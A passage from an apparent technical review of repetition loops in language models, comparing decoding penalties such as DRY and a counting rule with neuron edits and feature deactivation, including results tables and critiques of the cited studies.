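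As predicted, the model often went back and forth between the start and the central node. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, while picking one of the five paths at random would succeed in 20 percent. Shorter paths made the right choice easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

Sampling reduced the loops but did not correct what the model had learned. In a version whose training walks sometimes took a wrong path, the model reached the goal 72 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

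A real example looks similar. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up twelve letters into two-letter words and find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. It got stuck repeating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before this loop and had this student model and its teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. This result fits risk aversion well, but it comes from a single problem.

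The second proposed cause is that a transformer's small errors persist. In another version of the task, the training walks choose among the five paths at random and return to the start after reaching a wrong end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model gave some paths a probability nearer 0.25 and others nearer 0.15, and it tended to favor the same paths each time it returned to the start. With greedy decoding, the model therefore kept taking the same wrong path and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time. With sampling, the model reached the goal about 99 percent of the time.

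The model's second choice also stayed the same between 60 percent of consecutive visits, compared with the 25 percent we would expect if the top choice stayed the same and the second were random. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model could not have been copying it from an earlier visit. This persistence in the model's preferences would explain why OpenThinker3-1.5B kept returning to the same mistake in the divisibility problem.

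Neither cause explains every reasoning loop. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. It often found the answer and then, instead of stopping, kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

### Why a loop becomes harder to leave

Real models become more confident in repeating a loop as it continues. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the path-finding task by changing one in a thousand training examples into a walk that goes back and forth between the start and the central node. Early in a walk, the change made almost no difference. But once the model had looped several times, the probability that it would jump back again rose toward 1. Without the looping examples, that probability stayed about the same however long the loop lasted.

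A short calculation shows that the model was right to become more confident. In a normal training walk, going from the start to the central node and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In a looping example it is certain. After k such cycles, the odds that the text is a looping example are therefore about

0.001 × (1 / 0.21)ᵏ.

This gives a probability of about 10 percent after three cycles, 71 percent after five and 98 percent after seven. Looping examples are rare, but after seven cycles hardly any other kind of text fits, so even a perfect learner would expect the loop to continue.

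This is relevant to whether looping is ordinary copying. The model trained without looping examples did not grow more confident just because its context was repetitive, since it had learned from its data that earlier jumps don't help predict the next one. In ordinary text, earlier repetition does help predict what comes next, because a line that has appeared five times in a row may well belong to a table, a refrain or a damaged web page. The growing confidence that Xu and colleagues measured may be correct for such text but harmful when the repetition is the model's own mistake.

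### Neurons and features in reasoning loops

Most of this evidence concerns whole layers, attention patterns or output probabilities. The closest study of individual neurons is by Lazaridis and colleagues, who used loops recorded with reasoning turned on to choose which neurons to edit. With reasoning on, these edits worked better than random edits in the 31B model and E4B, but not in E2B. They also edited 100 neurons in LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Liquid AI. This reduced loops from 4 to 1 in nine held-out runs, but one of five random edits did just as well.

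When the two larger Gemma models had 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to work with, the edits mostly turned exact repetition into endless self-correction, in which the model kept rewording sentences such as "Let me start over". Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping and suggest that it occurs when the model needs a fact it can't recall, which suppressing the copying can't supply. In the 26B model, they also switched off parts linked to self-correction. This removed exact loops late in the text but caused failures on prompts that had worked before, perhaps because the same parts help with useful checking.

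Studies with sparse autoencoders leave a similar gap. The repetition features in *Qwen-Scope* come from Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason, but the team found them in text that was already repeating. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) examines reasoning in the distilled 7B model. When the researchers suppressed the model's most active features, its reasoning became longer and less informative, with more remarks about its own thinking. This resembles a loop of ideas, but the study isn't about loops, and the researchers chose the features for being active in general.

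No published study seems to have checked whether the repetition neurons or features found in ordinary text also drive loops in reasoning. To test this, one could rank a reasoning model's neurons on ordinary looping text, as Hiraoka and Inui did, and then record those neurons during a statement loop. If they became active only when the words began to repeat, they would belong to the copying stage, and something else would have made the ideas start to cycle. If they were already active while the wording still varied, switching them off at that point would show whether they help to start the loop.

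## Do activation interventions beat decoding penalties?

Decoding penalties are the standard remedy for loops, and they require no knowledge of a model's neurons or features. An activation intervention is worth the extra work only if it stops more loops, harms other text less, or removes a cause that penalties leave in place. Few studies compare the two directly, and none of the comparisons below includes DRY, a penalty designed specifically for loops.

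### How penalties change the scores

Suppose a token has logit z and has already occurred c times in the text. The three common penalties replace z with a lower value:

- repetition penalty: z/ρ if z is positive, or zρ if z is negative, with ρ above 1
- presence penalty: z − β
- frequency penalty: z − αc

N-gram blocking is stricter. It forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text.

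The first three penalties ignore word order, so they lower the score of a line break or the word "the" as readily as that of a word in a loop. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe and test DRY, which penalizes a token only if it would continue an earlier passage. DRY looks for the longest passage that ends the current text and also occurs earlier, followed by that token. If this passage is m tokens long, the new logit is

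z′ = z − λ b^(m − a) when m ≥ a,

and otherwise the logit doesn't change. The usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. To protect formatting, a match can't extend across a "sequence breaker" (a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk), and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves.

For example, a model might be continuing the text "I added a little basil. I added a little", where each word and the period is one token. The only candidates for the next token are "basil", with a logit of 5, and "salt", which hasn't appeared yet, with a logit of 3. The last four tokens occurred earlier and were followed by "basil", so m = 4 and DRY subtracts 0.8 × 1.75² = 2.45 from its logit. If the text contains the full sentence twice, m = 10 and DRY subtracts about 70. The table shows the probability of "basil" under each method if the original logits stay the same.

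| Method | One earlier copy | Two earlier copies |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Repetition penalty, ρ = 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Presence penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Frequency penalty, α = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| N-gram blocking, n = 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DRY | 0.39 | almost 0 |

In a real loop, the original logit of "basil" would usually rise with each copy, so a fixed penalty would fall further behind.

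In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) point out another flaw in the repetition penalty. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change the penalty's strength. If the logits were 15 and 13 instead of 5 and 3, "basil" would still have a probability of 0.88 before the penalty. But dividing 15 by 1.2 gives 12.5, which is below 13, so "salt" would now be more likely.

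### How well DRY works

Weidmann and colleagues published their evaluation in August 2026. The main tests used Qwen 2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B, with prompts ranging from dialogue and stories to formatted output and exact copying. Their "loop rate" is the share of generated tokens that extend a match of at least four tokens with earlier text, not the share of outputs that loop. Reusing a stock phrase raises the rate slightly, and correctly copying a long passage raises it a lot.

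| Method | Tokens extending a match of 4 or more | Tokens extending a match of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 0% |
| Penalties on random tokens | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% |

DRY also cut the rate for four-token matches from 8.8 to 4.2 percent in Llama-3-70B and from 7.6 to 3.9 percent in GPT-OSS-120B.

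This measure favors DRY because it counts the event that DRY penalizes. The random control is also weak. It penalized random tokens as often as DRY intervened, but most tokens have almost no chance of being chosen, so penalizing them rarely changes the output. Penalizing the most likely token at random steps would be a harder test. The n-gram blocking figures don't fit the listed setting, n = 4. That setting forbids every repeated four-token sequence, so both of its rates should be zero.

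More independent evidence comes from human raters, three of whom compared each of 600 pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5-7B. They judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48 percent of comparisons and worse in 7 percent, with no clear difference in fluency or formatting. Against a repetition penalty of 1.15, DRY won on formatting in 64 percent and lost in 8 percent, and some raters noted that the repetition penalty had broken bulleted lists. The breakers explain much of DRY's advantage here. In a separate test on formatted output, DRY penalized a required token at 1.2 percent of steps with the breakers and at 28.4 percent without them.

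DRY performs worse when the prompt calls for repetition. Weidmann and colleagues treat a lower match rate as an improvement even on prompts that ask for an exact copy, where extending a match is correct. They don't report how many copies were accurate. Chen and Wang tested DRY on 12 tasks that ask for a sentence, paragraph or chorus several times. It cut the success rate from 95 to 10 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91 to 12 percent in Qwen3-4B. In ten other tasks, the models had to copy the same note of more than 25 tokens into every record of a table or data file. With DRY, both models scored zero on all ten. The models put extra spaces into the later copies, which broke the match and so avoided the penalty.

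DRY can also damage reasoning, though Weidmann and colleagues found almost no change in Llama-3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 92.1 percent without DRY, 92.0 percent with it, and 88.4 percent with a repetition penalty. Chen and Wang tested smaller models on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500.

| Model | Benchmark | No penalty | DRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% |
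| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% |

A derivation has to repeat expressions, and DRY penalizes even short matches. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2), then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Chen and Wang let DRY look back 4,096 tokens, four times as far as in the other study. Even with the shorter range, Qwen3-4B scored 9.2 points lower on MATH-500 with DRY than without it.

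### Why some loops survive a penalty

Chen and Wang call a loop locked once every token in the cycle has a probability of at least p, so that top-p sampling can't leave it. They show that a penalty with an upper limit only raises the probability at which the lock sets in. If q is the original probability of the token that continues the loop, and a penalty lowers its logit by at most D, that step stays locked when

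ln(q / (1 − q)) ≥ ln(p / (1 − p)) + D.

With p = 0.9, a penalty of 3 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.9945, which is often too little. After 200 copies of a sentence, the left side of the formula was typically between 6 and 18 in the eleven models tested, and even 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.9975. In ten of these models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77 percent of the repeated passages locked.

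A frequency penalty grows with each repetition, so it can eventually overcome any fixed advantage the repeated tokens have. But llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits the penalty. When Chen and Wang counted over a much longer stretch in Llama-3.1-8B, with a mild penalty of 0.1, the share of requested list items that the model produced fell from 66.1 to 43.3 percent.

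DRY's penalty normally grows even faster, but the breakers can cap it. If every line of a loop has six tokens before the line break, a match can be at most five tokens long, and the penalty can't exceed 0.8 × 1.75³ = 4.3, however often the line repeats. With eight tokens, the limit is 13.1. Loops of short list items or data records are therefore the hardest for DRY to stop. Across four sets of generations, Chen and Wang found 233 loops without DRY and 109 with it. In all 109, the longest stretch without a breaker was at most seven tokens, as expected from this calculation.

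### Deactivating features or sampling differently

Yao and colleagues compared feature deactivation with several decoding methods. Each cell in the table gives their scores for repeated words under greedy decoding, top-p sampling and feature deactivation.

| Model | Enumeration questions | Academic questions | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.36 / 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.13 / 0.14 |
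| Gemma-2-2B | 0.28 / 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.22 / 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 / 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.25 / 0.11 |

Deactivation had the lowest score, or tied for it, in eight of the nine cases, but the paper reports its improvement over the worst alternative. On enumeration questions, which are the most likely to cause loops, the reported improvement for Gemma-2-2B is 0.18. That is the improvement over beam search (0.31), which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable. The improvement over ordinary top-p sampling is only 0.01, and perplexity was nearly the same, at 17.2 with deactivation and 16.7 with top-p.

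The differences on the other questions are larger but harder to interpret, because longer answers reuse more common words. Different answer lengths might also explain why Llama-3.1-8B unexpectedly scored higher with top-p than with greedy decoding on academic questions.

These scores also conflict with the paper's own ablation results, in which deactivating features in Gemma-2-2B gave an enumeration score between 0.20 and 0.36, depending on the layer and the number of features, rather than 0.13. Yao and colleagues don't explain the difference when discussing either table. The two experiments may have chosen tokens differently. The no-intervention scores in the ablation table nearly match greedy decoding, while the perplexity of 17.2 is close to that of top-p and twice that of greedy decoding (8.5). If the experiment that gave 0.13 combined deactivation with sampling, most of the drop from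 0.28 to 0.13 came from the sampling. This is a guess, because the perplexities for the other questions don't follow the same pattern. The same experiment may also have deactivated features in both layers at once.

Yao and colleagues didn't test a repetition penalty, so we can't tell from their table whether deactivation beats one. A fair test would keep the sampling method fixed and compare no intervention, feature deactivation, a repetition penalty and DRY on the same questions.

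### Editing neurons or adding a repetition penalty

Lazaridis and colleagues compared an internal edit with a repetition penalty in the two larger Gemma 4 models. They used three list prompts that often caused loops, with eight random seeds and limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which gave 48 runs per condition. The edit removed neurons in the 31B model and three experts (feed-forward networks that the model uses selectively) in the 26B model. The repetition penalty was 1.15.

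| Model | Intervention | Looped | Kept correcting itself until the limit | Ended naturally without a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | Penalty | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B | Edit | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B | Both | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | Penalty | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B | Edit | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B | Both | 7 | 19 | 20 |

The edit and the penalty removed similar numbers of loops, but fewer answers ended naturally with the edit than with no intervention. The penalty doubled the number of natural endings in the 26B model but made little difference in the 31B model. Differences of two or three runs mean little because the two token limits used the same prompts and seeds.

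The edit also hurt some answers that had been fine. At the 4,000-token limit, the unedited 31B model completed the list of 88 constellations in five of eight runs, and the edited model did so in one. The unedited model usually checked at the end of its reasoning that it had covered every letter of the alphabet, and the edit mostly removed this check.

The penalty's side effects depend on its strength and on the model. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B 30 times for a long program in the language Rust. Penalties of 1.15 or less did no visible harm, but a penalty of 1.30 corrupted at least 20 of the programs. The model had to reuse the command `writeln!`, and because the penalty made that name less likely, it wrote `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The 31B model wrote clean programs even at 1.30. E4B with three neurons edited needed no penalty and also passed all 30 runs, so for this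 small model, the edit looks like a good alternative to a strong penalty.

### A broader comparison in protein models

Protein models can also get stuck repeating a single amino acid or a short motif such as AGAGAG. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares more methods than either text study, using ESM-3 and ProtGPT2, the latter of which generates proteins one token at a time.

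Their repetition score rises as a sequence becomes less repetitive. It combines the entropy of the amino acids, the share of two- and three-letter sequences that are distinct, and a term for long runs of one amino acid:

1 − (total length of all runs of four or more) / (sequence length).

A 100-letter protein with one run of 12 alanines and another of three glycines scores 0.88 on this last term, because the glycine run is too short to count.

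They also estimated how likely each protein was to fold into a stable shape by averaging two confidence scores from the structure predictor AlphaFold. This matters because a method could remove repetition by producing random sequences that don't fold. AlphaFold's confidence is only a stand-in for a laboratory test of folding, and it doesn't show that a protein would do anything useful.

The table gives the results for ProtGPT2 when it wrote proteins from scratch. Higher is better in both columns. The ranges cover three protein databases that the researchers used to set up the internal methods.

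| Method | Repetition score | Folding score |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.728 | 0.621 |
| Higher temperature | 0.756 | 0.612 |
| Top-p sampling | 0.714 | 0.608 |
| N-gram blocking | 0.736 | 0.613 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.780 | 0.622 |
| Neuron deactivation | 0.718–0.734 | 0.610–0.615 |
| Steering with a probe's direction | 0.722–0.735 | 0.607–0.624 |
| The researchers' steering method | 0.824–0.845 | 0.703–0.722 |

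The plain repetition penalty beat neuron deactivation on both measures, and did so again when the model continued the start of a natural protein. Zhang and colleagues write that only their method reduced repetition while consistently keeping the folding score at least as high as before, but in their table the repetition penalty did too. In ESM-3, which fills in hidden positions, neuron deactivation did better and moderately improved both measures for proteins generated from scratch.

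In one study of protein language models, the study's own method beat every alternative by a wide margin. It takes the average activation for a group of varied proteins, subtracts the average for a group of repetitive ones, and adds the difference to the model's activations during generation. The two groups have similar folding scores, so the difference shouldn't simply represent good folding.

But the groups may also differ in where their proteins came from. In the example Zhang and colleagues plot, the varied proteins come from a database of natural proteins, while ESM-3 generated the repetitive ones. The direction could therefore represent the difference between natural and generated proteins, which would also explain why the folding score rose. Taking both groups from the output of one model would rule this out. If the result still held, it would be the best evidence so far that steering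 can beat a penalty, though only for proteins.

### Stopping a loop that has already started

A permanent edit and a penalty on reused tokens both affect every text. Another approach is to intervene only when signs of a loop appear.

Chen and Wang do this by counting the earlier places, c, where the last 24 tokens also appear followed by the same candidate token. Once c reaches 2, they subtract 0.8 × 3^(c − 2) from that token's logit. The penalty is 0.8 when c = 2, 7.2 when c = 4 and about 65 when c = 6. Line breaks and other breakers don't interrupt the count. The table shows the results for 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and data files, from five models.

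| Method | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| Counting rule | 92 | 1 |
| DRY and counting rule | 34 | 0 |

With both methods on, the few remaining loops in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B typically ended after five or six repetitions. The counting rule alone kept accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 within about one point of the original. Qwen3-4B reasons at length before it answers, so the rule seems safe for at least some reasoning models.

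Some exact loops turned into near-repeats. When the researchers added the rule to DRY in Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs that had no exact loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9 to 12.2 percent. The share with either kind of repetition still fell from 21.1 to 14.4 percent, so most of the improvement was real. However, Qwen3-4B produced only 38 percent of the requested list items with both methods, compared with 34 percent without a penalty.

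The counting rule doesn't distinguish a loop from a refrain that the user asked for. On a stricter set of copying tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 126 of 160 runs without a penalty, in 76 with the counting rule and in 29 with DRY.

Other methods use internal signals or change the model's memory of the text. LoopGuard, by Xu and colleagues, stopped nearly all the loops it was tested on, while the attention method in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* left most loops running. The monitor in *Circular Reasoning* can give a warning before the text repeats, but most of its alarms would be false where loops are rare. Restarting the reasoning at every alarm would discard a lot of good work. A milder response, such as briefly raising the temperature, would make false alarms less harmful.

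A rule that waits for exact copies acts later than a detector that monitors the model's internals, but it needs only the text and the token scores. Researchers could test whether internal monitoring is worth the trouble by triggering the same intervention with each detector and comparing how many final answers are correct.

### Which method to use

For exact loops in text, the evidence currently favors decoding methods. They work on many models without requiring anyone to find the right components, and the counting rule stopped almost every loop from running to the limit. But the studies used different models and prompts, and no one has directly compared the best penalty with the best internal edit.

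| Method | What it requires | Cost while generating | Effect on benign repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, presence or frequency penalty | Token scores | Very low | Discourages every reused token, including formatting |
| DRY | Token scores | 1.3% slower on average in three small models | Protects formatting but prevents most requested copying |
| Counting rule | Token scores | About 5% slower when added to DRY | Interferes from about the third copy |
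| Permanent neuron edit | Model weights | None | Preserved a list of U.S. states; requested copying untested |
| Feature deactivation | Internal activations and a trained SAE | Low for a few known features | Untested |
| Deleting cached text | The key-value cache | Acts only after detection | May delete text that the model still needs to copy |

Much of the work for an internal method comes before anyone uses it, because someone has to train an SAE or search for neurons, then check the result on new prompts. Running the intervention can take little compute. With the ReLU encoder that Yao and colleagues describe, a program can calculate ten chosen features without calculating the thousands of others. With an SAE that keeps only the most active features, the program has to calculate all of them first to determine which to keep.

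Internal edits could still harm benign repetition less than DRY does, but the evidence is thin. Doan and colleagues found that removing middle-layer repetition neurons did little damage to in-context learning, but they don't state how many loops it stopped. Weakening induction heads as the text grows would affect correct copying as well as loops. The copying tasks that exposed DRY's weakness would be a good test for all these edits.

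Training is a third option. It can change the model's preference for the loop instead of overriding it, but it isn't reliable either. Preference training removed every detected loop in Qwen3.5-4B, but in Gemma 4 E4B, for which Lazaridis and colleagues had only 2,080 training pairs, 18 of 96 answers looped before training and 18 looped after. Training Qwen3.5-4B for longer left at least 23 loops in 400 answers and sharply lowered six of seven capability scores.

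A decoding penalty leaves the model's computation unchanged at the step where it acts, but the token it forces becomes part of the text and changes every later computation. A single different word may therefore be enough to end the loop for good. An internal edit may not remove the loop's cause, since it may weaken only one of several components that promote the repeated token. If that token's logit is 10 above the next highest and the edit narrows the gap by 2, greedy decoding will continue the loop exactly as before.

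Researchers could compare both kinds of method on the same scale by measuring how far an edit lowers this lead, before any penalty is applied, after two, five and twenty copies. They could then break the same loop with either an edit or a penalty, turn that method off after 50 tokens and measure how often the model starts repeating again. If it started repeating again as often after the edit as after the penalty, there would be little reason to say that the edit had removed the cause.
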